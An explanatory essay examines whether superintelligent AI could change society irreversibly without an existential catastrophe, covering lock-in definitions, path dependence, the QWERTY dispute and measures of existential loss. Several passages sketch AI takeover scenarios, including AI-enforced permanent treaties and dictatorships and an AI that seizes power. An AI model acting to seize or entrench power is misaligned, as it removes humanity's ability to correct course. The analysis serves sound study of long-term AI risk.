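# Could Superintelligent AI Change Society Irreversibly Without an Existential Catastrophe?

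## What does the claim say?

Some people who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) think very advanced AI could change society permanently without causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential for a good future. Humanity would survive and keep most of its prospects, but nobody could undo the change.

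In one possible future, some decades from now, AI systems do most of the work, an ordinary household lives as only the rich do today, and no war or plague has killed large numbers of people. When those systems arrived, governments signed a treaty that divided the resources of other star systems among them in proportion to each signatory's wealth that year. They built the AI systems that run their armies and police to uphold the treaty, and to stop anyone from building systems that would not. Three generations later, most people think the shares are unfair. They can say so and vote accordingly, but the shares stay as they are. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, presents two parts of this story as plausible. AI systems could enforce treaties indefinitely, and the first owners of star systems could keep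 them for ever if defence is much easier than attack.

The claim has three parts: superintelligent AI causes a change in society, nobody can undo the change, and the result is not an existential catastrophe. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

If a later coalition found a way round the enforcement systems and the treaty lapsed after eighty years, AI would have caused a large but reversible change without a catastrophe. History gives some reason to doubt that any change would be irreversible, since civilisation has been in flux for as long as there are records of it. Forethought accepts this but argues that new technology could end the flux.

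It can be harder to notice when the causal part of the claim fails. Governments might have drawn up the same treaty without AI, in which case AI made no difference. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) face this problem in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. They think mass surveillance could irreversibly change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent, but that whether this happens depends more on politics than on technology. The claim doesn't require AI to be the only cause, but it does require that without AI, the change would not have happened or people could have reversed it. The essay *past and future trajectory changes* similarly defines a trajectory change, a lasting change in how well the future goes, to exclude developments that would have happened anyway a little later.

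An existential catastrophe can happen even if humanity survives. If the treaty's enforcers became a permanent worldwide tyranny, everyone might still be alive and well fed, but most writers on the subject would call it an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds the case of an AI that takes power, creates a future of almost no value and conserves the human species much as people conserve giant pandas. The philosopher Nick Beckstead treats the difference as one of degree, contrasting drastic curtailment of humanity's potential with small but important lasting changes. People disagree about where the line between them falls.

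Some people who expect superintelligent AI would deny that there is anything in between. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues against this all-or-nothing view, on which everything depends on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. If alignment fails, humanity loses control permanently. If it succeeds, people use AI to solve all their other problems, presumably including unfair treaties. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some hard decisions will come before aligned superintelligence does, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Alignment also may not fix the unfair treaty, because AI aligned with the signatories would defend their unfair shares effectively if they wanted to keep them.

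An irreversible change could also be good. Governments could use the same kind of enforcement to secure basic rights, so that no later dictator or majority could bring back slavery or torture. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives the elimination of all disease as an example of a change that would make the world better at every later time. Many real cases would probably be mixed. For example, a generation that permanently fixed a list of rights would leave out anyone it had failed to think of, perhaps including digital minds (AI systems or simulated brains that might have experiences or interests).

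### Abilities and effects

Two common terms for advanced AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, describe what it can do. AGI can do essentially all intellectual tasks at least as well as a human. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly all of them.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, whatever abilities produce that effect. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy introduced its version of the term in 2016, for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers kept taking this to mean something much smaller, on the scale of what business writers call a fourth industrial revolution, so Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the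 effects of the Black Death and both world wars. Open Philanthropy suggests in a footnote that the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, although most of them were still to come. If so, a society could pass the point of no return long before anyone can see the change.

### Three levels of transformative AI

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found this definition, and three others in use, too ambiguous. They also objected to the assumption that only human-like AI deserves serious concern. So they turned to the economic history of technology and found that large changes differed in breadth (how many areas of life they affected) and in extremity (how much those areas changed). They used these differences to define three levels of change.

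| Level | What AI could irreversibly change | Historical analogue | AI that might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Wider use of existing surveillance tools; drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity; the internal combustion engine | Practical language interfaces; automated decision-making |
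| Radically transformative | Most important aspects of life, strongly enough to bend the long-run measures of progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks |

Nuclear weapons transformed war and relations between great powers but had much less effect on other areas. Electricity affected almost everything, but on its own it does not seem to have shifted long-run measures of human well-being the way the industrial revolution did.

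Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that all these cases involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. They describe two ways a technology can produce it. People may come to depend on the technology, as they have on electricity. Trying to abolish electricity now would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people by disrupting healthcare and trade. A technology may also change everyone's incentives, as nuclear weapons did for the great powers. The criterion excludes some real harms, such as racial and gender bias in AI systems. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that the past century's progress against such bias shows it is reversible to a significant degree.

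The argument generalizes from a handful of episodes, which historians may well have singled out because their effects lasted. Its three levels are still useful for sorting cases, and none of them requires human-level ability, which people tend to miss when they discuss superintelligence. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought the AI of their day could reach the narrow level simply through wider use. They thought even radical transformation was possible without fully human-level AI, for instance through many separate services that together cover most jobs.

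This also makes one version of the claim easy to satisfy. If electricity counts as irreversible, so will almost any technology that people come to rely on, and AI may already be one. But industrial countries would have had electricity sooner or later, whoever built the first power station, whereas the shares in the treaty could easily have been different, and ownership continues to depend on who happened to be rich that year. Social scientists call an outcome path-dependent when it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. The claim is most interesting when a change is both path-dependent and irreversible.

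Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count AI as radically transformative, the top level, if it reverses trends that people had thought practically irreversible. Their example is the economic inequality that colonialism left behind, which such AI might erase or entrench further. An arrangement that nobody knows how to undo in one decade may therefore become reversible in the next, unless the people who want to keep it also control the new technology.

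### What superintelligence would add

Electricity persists without anyone enforcing it. Superintelligence might allow somebody to choose a particular arrangement and make it persist.

Forethought gives several reasons. Regimes have often fallen through their leaders' mistakes, and superintelligent planners would make fewer mistakes and see further ahead. New inventions have also upset old orders, but a society that had reached technological maturity, meaning it had discovered essentially everything there is to discover, would face no more such upheavals. Rivals have overthrown regimes too, but if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could soon become decisive. The leader could then become a hegemon, meaning a state, alliance or other group that no rival can challenge militarily or economically. These arguments concern machines that nobody has yet built, and Forethought assumes throughout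 that AGI would probably set off explosive technological development. If progress after AGI were slow, rivals would have time to catch up and the case would be much weaker.

MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once the AI total rivals the human one, the combined effort would grow much faster, and they think this would produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development, which has to wait for slow experiments.

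To show how this could affect decisions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and far riskier. Because human thought does not speed up along with the technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the century's inventions arriving at their actual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Haste makes people more likely to make an irreversible decision badly, or to fail to notice that they have made one, though it does not by itself make a decision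 irreversible.

### AI in late 2026

Forecasters disagree widely about how close such systems are. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, made its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, 2027 will probably bring AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from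 a panel that answered in April and May, before METR's estimate. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected this in 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, expected it in 2047 on the same condition. The panel counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project has overestimated the pace of AI progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the group's earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The panel's experts seem to have underestimated the pace. They expected AI to manage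 software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026, but an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that other forecasters also shortened their timelines after METR's estimate, and that many sceptics remain.

The claim does not depend on the early dates. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, a decade before the median date for AGI. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to an effect on the scale of electricity, 24% to one on the scale of agriculture and 11% to one comparable with the rise of humans, which makes a 70% chance of an effect at least as large as electricity's. But the question was only about size, and an effect that large could still leave people free to revise the arrangements that came with it.

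## When does a social change count as irreversible?

Many lasting arrangements can be changed, but not by everyone who wants to change them. Suppose the treaty that divided the star systems allows the shares to be amended if every signatory government agrees, and the enforcement systems would then uphold the new shares. The governments of the richest countries, which gained most from the treaty, have always voted no. Whether the shares are irreversible depends on which of four definitions one uses.

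### Four definitions

*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) defines a change as irreversible, in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's restatement, if its effects last a long time, nobody can undo it except perhaps at enormous cost, and nothing else could do the job of whatever it made, damaged or removed. The treaty's effects have lasted three generations, but the other two conditions are less clear. Amending the treaty takes only a vote, so the cost is low unless one counts what the rich countries would lose. Whether a poor country can replace the star systems it never got depends on why it wanted them. Payments from the owners would be an adequate substitute if it wanted income, but not if it wanted somewhere for its people to govern themselves. Verbruggen allows for this by making substitutability depend on how much weight people give to a thing's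 strict identity and how much to its function.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone build on this definition but add the word "practically", since it is very hard to be sure that a change is irreversible even in theory. Their test is whether any motivated group could undo the change. By this test the shares are irreversible, because the people who want new shares have no way to get them, and the governments that could agree to new shares don't want to. But an election in each of the rich countries might produce governments willing and able to amend the treaty, without any change in technology.

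The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Whether the shares meet this definition depends on who is trying to change them. A farmer in a poor country has almost no chance, while the rich governments could do it easily. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reject Ord's definition for this reason in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). Applying it requires specifying who counts as having which options, and they think this is often difficult, for instance with AI systems that people have built to dislike certain changes. The treaty's enforcement systems run every army, so in one sense they could end the treaty at any time, but their makers built them never to want to.

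Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by uncertainty instead. A feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. Before the signing, the star systems might have gone to all countries equally, or to whoever reached them first. Afterwards one division was by far the most likely, so the signing was a lock-in event. This definition applies whether the rich governments are unable to amend the treaty or merely unwilling.

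Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman measure uncertainty in this definition from the viewpoint of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, but who still treats things like the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. If the definition used a real person's uncertainty, a historian could lock in the future just by learning more about it.

### Rulers who could change course but never do

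In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill raises a different objection to definitions based on ability. A dictator who has arranged society to his liking could still change his mind, so a definition based on what people can do would class his regime as reversible even if he never did and it lasted forever. MacAskill thinks rulers like this are among the central cases that people want the term "lock-in" to cover, although the term suggests a state that society cannot escape, perhaps because nobody has a good way out.

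MacAskill also rejects a simpler definition, on which a state of society is locked in if it will very probably persist. If "persist" means staying much the same, the definition leaves out a society stuck forever in a cycle of boom and bust, but a looser meaning would let in cases that nobody would call lock-in. Some events also have permanent effects even though no particular state persists. He imagines that either the United States or China becomes the global hegemon after the arrival of aligned superintelligence. The system of government might change dramatically over time in either case, but which country became hegemon could still affect how well the future goes.

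MacAskill calls the definition based on uncertainty the best he knows, but points out that it makes lock-in little more than a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp line where uncertainty becomes "notable" or a fall in it "significant". So he prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence. An effect qualifies if it could easily not have happened, if its expected duration is a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it predictably affects how good the future will be. The last condition suits his purpose of finding out whether people today can improve the long-run future, but it is too strict as a test of irreversibility. If all the world's languages but one died out and no record of them survived, the loss would be irreversible even if nobody could say whether it had made the future better or worse.

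Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their definition fails to separate a rash commitment from a settled, well-considered view. Suppose frightened governments agreed in a week on how to share out the star systems, and built enforcement systems that would accept no amendment. Suppose instead that the world argued about the star systems for two hundred years, settled on equal shares, and kept the amendment clause in case anyone had a better idea, which nobody has so far. A well-informed observer would expect the shares to last in both worlds, so both count as locked in, but only the people who kept the clause could correct a mistake.

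A definition based on ability classifies these two worlds correctly but misclassifies the dictator's. It therefore seems best to ask separately how likely an arrangement is to change and whether the people who live under it could change it if they came to want to. Either kind of irreversibility can develop gradually. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a group that first makes society stable in other ways, then reflects on its values for hundreds of years and slowly becomes surer of them. Its values could end up very stable without anyone having locked them in at a particular moment.

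### Lock-in that nobody intends

The governments in the example fixed the shares on purpose. A society can also lose its alternatives through many small choices that nobody intended as decisions for everyone. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur used a simple model to show how this can happen.

Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Users arrive one at a time in random order, as their old equipment wears out, and each must pick one technology and keep it. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, perhaps because engineers improve it with experience or because users gain from having compatible equipment. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway gauge, which is more useful to a railway the more of its connecting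 lines use it.

Suppose A-lovers value technology A at 10 and technology B at 6, B-lovers value them the other way round, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. If *m* people have adopted A and *n* have adopted B, then A is worth 6 + *m* to a B-lover and B is worth 10 + *n*. A B-lover therefore chooses A once *m* − *n* is more than 4, which happens when A leads by five. A-lovers also prefer A at that point, so everyone who arrives afterwards chooses A and its lead keeps growing. Likewise, if B gets five ahead, everyone who arrives afterwards chooses B.

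Until then, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses. One technology will eventually get five ahead, after 25 users on average if a user who is exactly indifferent follows his own taste. The order in which people arrive determines which technology wins. If five A-lovers arrive before five B-lovers, all ten adopt A, and the reverse order leads all ten to adopt B. If the two kinds alternate, each technology gets five users and the contest is still open. Even an economist who knew everyone's tastes exactly would have no better than a 50% chance of predicting the winner at the outset.

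Nobody here makes a mistake or wants to get rid of B, and in this version little is lost, since the technologies are equally good overall. But suppose each adopter adds 2 to the value of B and still only 1 to the value of A. If five A-lovers happen to come first, A is worth 11 to the next B-lover, while B, which has no users, is worth 10, so A wins as before. After a hundred adopters, A is worth 110 to A-lovers. If the same hundred people had adopted B, it would be worth 206 even to A-lovers.

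The result depends on the bonus from popularity continuing to grow. An earlier draft, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), notes that both technologies can survive if the benefits of adoption level off. If only the first three adopters in the example added to the bonus, popularity could never outweigh a difference of 4 in taste, and everyone would stick with their favourite. Popularity can also make a technology less attractive. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as builders run out of good sites for dams. In that case, users switch to the other technology when one gets too far ahead, so the market ends up split about evenly and early accidents stop mattering.

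A similar issue arises in scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that two prominent scenarios of this kind include only feedback that reinforces the trend and leave out the resistance and changes of attitude that could slow or reverse it. Arthur's model doesn't show how strong such resistance would be, but it suggests that anyone who predicts an unintended lock-in needs to show that the reinforcing feedback is, and will remain, stronger than whatever opposes it.

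### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example of unintended lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) traces the layout to the inventor Christopher Sholes, who rearranged his typewriter's keys around 1870 so that the typebars would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival machines soon had layouts that David considers more sensible, including one whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

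Then touch typing arrived, adapted to QWERTY from the beginning. Offices that bought QWERTY machines could find typists to use them, and people who learned QWERTY could find work in those offices. It was becoming cheaper for manufacturers to change their keyboards, but typists could not easily learn a new layout, so the manufacturers switched to QWERTY. By David's account, the industry was locked in to QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

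David thinks the typewriter industry standardised on the wrong system, the QWERTY keyboard. He cites wartime US Navy experiments with a rival keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. In those experiments, faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. The reported increase in production was about 74% (Library of Congress, 2023).

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. In a Navy study, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard went from 32 to 56 words a minute, while 18 who had further training on QWERTY went from 29 to only about 37. But the experimenters compared the first test with the last for Dvorak's keyboard, and the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for QWERTY, which hid some of the QWERTY group's progress. Liebowitz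 and Margolis calculate that averaging the early tests alone cut the measured gain on QWERTY by almost half. They also cite a report that Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, ran the experiment himself.

So the Navy study is very weak evidence. Its weakness doesn't prove the layouts are equally good, although Liebowitz and Margolis also draw on other typing experiments.

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that the past constrains the present all the time, often harmlessly, and that a choice sometimes turns out badly though nobody could have known. They doubt that markets often get stuck with a mistake that people know about and could feasibly avoid or correct, because somebody could usually make money by correcting it. They imagine two sites competing for 100 firms that benefit from being near one another. The owner of the site that is better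 in the long run could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting firms, and the owner of the other site only 1,450, so the better site should win even if it is less attractive to the first arrivals. Their real example is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS, which could record for longer, was outselling it within months of its launch.

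The two sides disagree about whether foresight helps. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that well-informed users who expect many others to follow will choose the technology that is better for a large number of users. Arthur finds that expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in worse. Both can be right, because whichever technology everyone expects to win does win. This holds even for the worse technology, since nobody gains by being the only person to choose the better one.

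The survival of an arrangement is good evidence of irreversibility only if people have seriously tried to change it. QWERTY has lasted, but if Dvorak's layout is no better, hardly anyone had a good reason to switch, and QWERTY's survival is weak evidence that people couldn't have replaced it. In January 1956 the US government, which could surely have afforded to retrain its typists, announced a trial of Dvorak's keyboard. According to the Library of Congress, the government decided a few months later to stay with QWERTY. Perhaps even a government could not switch, or perhaps it saw no point in trying.

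The argument from profit is weaker for political arrangements. The owner of a keyboard patent or a building site can make money from an improvement. Supporters of a fairer treaty can't own the idea, so they have to persuade governments to adopt it with no prospect of recovering their costs.

### Hysteresis

By the 1890s manufacturers could build typewriters that didn't need QWERTY to prevent jams, but they went on using it. This is an example of hysteresis, in which removing the cause of a change does not undo the change. The term comes from physics, where iron can stay magnetic after the magnet that magnetised it has gone.

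The same thing can happen with A and B. Go back to the version in which every adopter adds 1, and suppose the government pays each of the first five users 5 to choose A. Even a B-lover accepts, since A and the payment together are worth at least 11 to him and B is worth 10. When the payments stop, A leads by five and everyone goes on choosing it. If the government then wants the next five users to choose B, whatever their tastes, it has to offer the first A-lover more than 9, whereas at the outset it needed to offer a B-lover only a little more than 4 to choose A. If it waits until A leads by 100, it will have to offer the first A-lover more than 104, and a hundred new users will have to choose B before the two are level again.

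Hysteresis is weaker than irreversibility, because a hard enough push in the other direction may still reverse the change. But it means that people may be unable to undo a change even if they can identify and remove its cause. If someone found a way to shut down the treaty's enforcement systems after three generations, the owners would still have their star systems and everything they had built there.

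### Four questions for any alleged case

Anyone who calls a social change irreversible should be able to say which feature of it is irreversible, for whom, for how long, and at what level of effort or sacrifice.

Sometimes only one group can change an arrangement. A driver cannot change which side of the road her country drives on, but her government can, by ordering everyone to switch on the same morning. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman handle such cases by describing an institution as stable in the face of some things but not others. The treaty with the amendment clause is stable in the face of almost everything except the rich countries changing their minds, so anyone who wants different shares should probably start by trying to persuade those countries.

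People also mean very different lengths of time by "irreversible". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman find it useful to call the whole world's values locked in even if the lock-in eventually ends, as long as it lasts at least millions of years. The QWERTY keyboard layout has lasted about a century and a half. A treaty that lapsed after eighty years would be brief by comparison, but someone could live their whole life under it.

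How hard a social change is to undo is usually a matter of degree. Verbruggen describes a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. When people say that nobody can undo a change, they often mean that nobody is willing to do what reversal would take, which might be a year of retraining or a war. Reversal can also get harder with delay, as it does with A and B, so an estimate of its difficulty needs a date.

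Finally, one feature of a society may stay fixed while nearly everything else changes. Under the treaty, governments could fall and religions could die out without affecting the shares. MacAskill expects that the final distribution would depend heavily on the original one even if the owners sold or gave away some of their star systems. But evidence that the first owners' heirs will always be richer than other people is not enough to show that the exact shares will never change, which is a much less plausible claim.

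## Where does an existential catastrophe begin?

The treaty that divided the star systems leaves everyone alive and comfortable. Whether it could still be an existential catastrophe depends on how much later generations lose because of it, and on which alternative future one compares it with.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) sorts risks by scope and severity. A risk may threaten one person, a region or group, most of the world, many generations, or almost all the generations to come, which Bostrom calls pan-generational. The harm may be imperceptible, endurable (significant, but not enough to ruin people's quality of life) or crushing (death, or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life). He calls a risk existential if it is pan-generational and at least crushing.

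The treaty is pan-generational, since it binds everyone born after it, but hardly anyone would call it crushing. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be crushing for its victims, but it would not be pan-generational if the survivors' descendants recovered fully.

### Four classes of catastrophe

Bostrom defines four classes of existential risk in terms of technological maturity, by which he means a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

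- Human extinction is premature if it comes before humanity reaches technological maturity.
- In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never gets that far. Civilisation might collapse for good, collapse and recover over and over, or level off.
- In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them permanently.

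People survive in most of these futures. A world government that permanently blocked new technology would cause stagnation, and Bostrom suggests that constant surveillance and mind-altering drugs could make it impossible to overthrow. A tyranny that developed every technology but kept most people miserable would be a flawed realisation. An existential catastrophe doesn't require suffering either. In one of Bostrom's examples, machines without consciousness replace people, leaving a rich and capable civilisation with nobody to enjoy the wealth.

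Bostrom uses "irremediably" to mean that nobody can feasibly correct the flaw later, and "dismally" to mean that humanity can realise only a small part of the value it could otherwise have realised. A flawed realisation must meet both conditions, so a permanent change falls short of an existential catastrophe only if humanity can still realise more than a small part of that value.

A loss can be drastic even if nobody's life gets worse, because the comparison is with the lives people could have had. Bostrom, for example, would count it as permanent stagnation if progress levelled off for ever slightly above today's standard of living. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a guide to the terms by the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Ord making the same point about parents who decide not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but may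 have lost most of what adult life could have offered. Ord also thinks people might gladly choose such a future, for instance one in which they never recognise some serious injustice and so perpetuate it.

Bostrom defines extinction and stagnation by descriptive facts, but the other two classes require a value judgement. Two people could therefore agree about everything that will happen in a future but disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe. The descriptive classes avoid this problem, but they include every premature extinction, even though some versions of it are fairly benign according to some theories of value.

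### Actual and expected losses

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) tries to make "drastic" more exact. She counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the value that immediate, painless extinction would destroy. This definition works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves acknowledges that some views in population ethics deny this, and that people who hold them would need a different benchmark.

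In the simplest version of the definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. Nobody living under a new world dictatorship could then be sure that the takeover was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might still fall. Trivial acts could also qualify. Helping somebody across the road might slightly alter who is born later, and one of those people might found a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves finds it a little strange to call the help an existential catastrophe, but she doesn't think the definition leads to bad decisions, since nobody could have foreseen the result and refusing to help might have been just as disastrous.

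The alternative is to look at prospects. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, proposed a definition based on expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. In Greaves's version, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

*V* − *V*(C) > α × (*V* − *V*(X)),

where *V* is the expected value of the future as things stand, *V*(C) is its expected value if C happens, *V*(X) is its expected value if humanity dies out at once, and α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

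On this definition, a takeover that is almost certain to last is an existential catastrophe from the day it happens. If the regime falls anyway, Greaves would say that an existential eucatastrophe followed, meaning an event about as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. So an event can be an existential catastrophe without being strictly irreversible, if recovery was very unlikely.

### Whose probabilities?

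Greaves prefers to weight the average by evidential probabilities, the degrees of confidence that the available evidence supports. If the weights were each person's own degrees of confidence, someone becoming gloomy about humanity after a bad day would count as an existential catastrophe.

Even definitions based on the future's expected value can mislead. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that AI has made permanent, although only its inner circle knows this. A resistance movement forms with reasonable hopes of winning, then discovers the truth. The discovery greatly lowers the expected value of the future, so a definition that simply updates on the news would count the discovery itself as an existential catastrophe. But the catastrophe surely happened at the takeover. Greaves gets this result with an operation called counterfactual imaging, which in effect counts only what an event would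 bring about, and the discovery doesn't make the dictatorship permanent.

She also considers objective chances of the everyday kind, such as the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, which President Kennedy put at "somewhere between one out of three and even". A secretly permanent dictatorship would have almost no objective chance of falling, whatever anyone believed, so this approach also places the catastrophe at the takeover. But biology, psychology and the social sciences might each give a different chance, and it is unclear which to use. Greaves slightly prefers evidential probabilities for this reason.

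### Loss of potential

Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential, but they leave "potential" vague. One could define humanity's potential as the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves objects that this definition would exclude a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown, which is exactly the kind of event the term should cover. The best future would still be possible under the dictatorship, so no potential would be lost.

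Ord has also considered measuring potential by the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. Greaves replies that a permanent tyranny is catastrophic because nobody expects it to follow the best policy. MacAskill makes a similar objection to ability-based definitions of lock-in. Greaves concludes that any satisfactory account of potential amounts to expected value, and that using expected value directly is clearer.

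She does add the word "permanent" on practical grounds, because she thinks the cases that worry people in the real world all involve lasting losses. Without that word, an existential catastrophe could be over within two centuries, for example if a sadist created an astronomical number of tortured people and then died, and the world returned to normal.

### Losing 5%, 50% or 95%

Whether the treaty counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Suppose that the expected value of the future would be 100 without the treaty, and that extinction would reduce it to 0. Suppose also that the owners of the star systems could amend the treaty whenever they liked, but everyone has conclusive evidence that they never will. The treaty then permanently removes 5%, 50% or 95% of the value, depending on how badly the owners use their star systems.

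| Value removed | Expected value, α = 90% | Expected value, α = 50% | Best future still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Not existential | Not existential | Not existential |
| 50% | Not existential | Exactly on the line | Not existential |
| 95% | Existential | Existential | Not existential |

The last column is the same in every row because the owners could still amend the treaty, which is a good reason to reject that column's definition. The middle row is harder to settle. Greaves's formula requires a loss greater than α, so a loss of exactly 50% does not qualify at the lower threshold. A loss of 51% would qualify there, but not at the higher threshold. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, but says that after an existential catastrophe "very little remains" of humanity's potential. A 51% loss would leave almost half, so he would presumably say that even this falls short.

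The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose that humanity has one chance in ten of a future worth 1,000 and will otherwise soon die out, so the expected value is again 100. Governments then sign a treaty that guarantees a future worth 80 and permanently rules out anything better. Expected value falls by only 20%, which is not an existential catastrophe at either threshold, but the value of the best possible future falls from 1,000 to 80, a loss of 92%. Bostrom's explanation of "dismally" seems to support counting the treaty as an existential catastrophe, since it compares the outcome with what humanity could otherwise have realised. Among people who measure losses by expected value, pessimists about humanity's prospects will therefore call fewer mediocre lock-ins existential than optimists will.

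A loss of around half the value may be unusual. In a forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, one commenter argues that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave less than 10% of the value, and would therefore be existential catastrophes. The commenter accepts an exception if the universe is split evenly between a civilisation that will do good things with its share and one that won't.

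### Trajectory changes

The usual name for permanent changes of every size is "trajectory change", a term from Beckstead's *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). He pictures the world's development as a collection of graphs that show, over time, how rich people are, which technologies they have, how happy they are and how well things are going overall. A good deed may have immediate benefits, bring later developments forward, or alter the course of the graphs, which is what Beckstead calls a trajectory change.

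Edison's light bulb mainly made progress happen sooner, because somebody else would have invented one later. The US Constitution is a better example of a trajectory change, because it could easily have been different and is now difficult to amend. Beckstead's examples range from small trajectory changes, such as losing a much-loved species of dolphin, to extreme ones, such as preventing an existential catastrophe.

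Bostrom replied to Beckstead by email that existential catastrophe already includes many trajectory changes, such as becoming permanently stuck in "some radically suboptimal state". He accepted that the concept is less useful if likely futures are spread evenly between very good and very bad. But he raised the possibility that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best course anyway. Few changes would then permanently reduce the future's value by 5% or 50%, because later generations would make up the loss. Beckstead agreed that whether civilisations converge in this way is a key question. He argued that unless people can be highly confident that they do, people can't conclude from the future's enormous value alone that reducing existential risk is more important than creating other good trajectory changes. The same question matters for Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of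 thumb to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, because Forethought accepts that focusing only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless.

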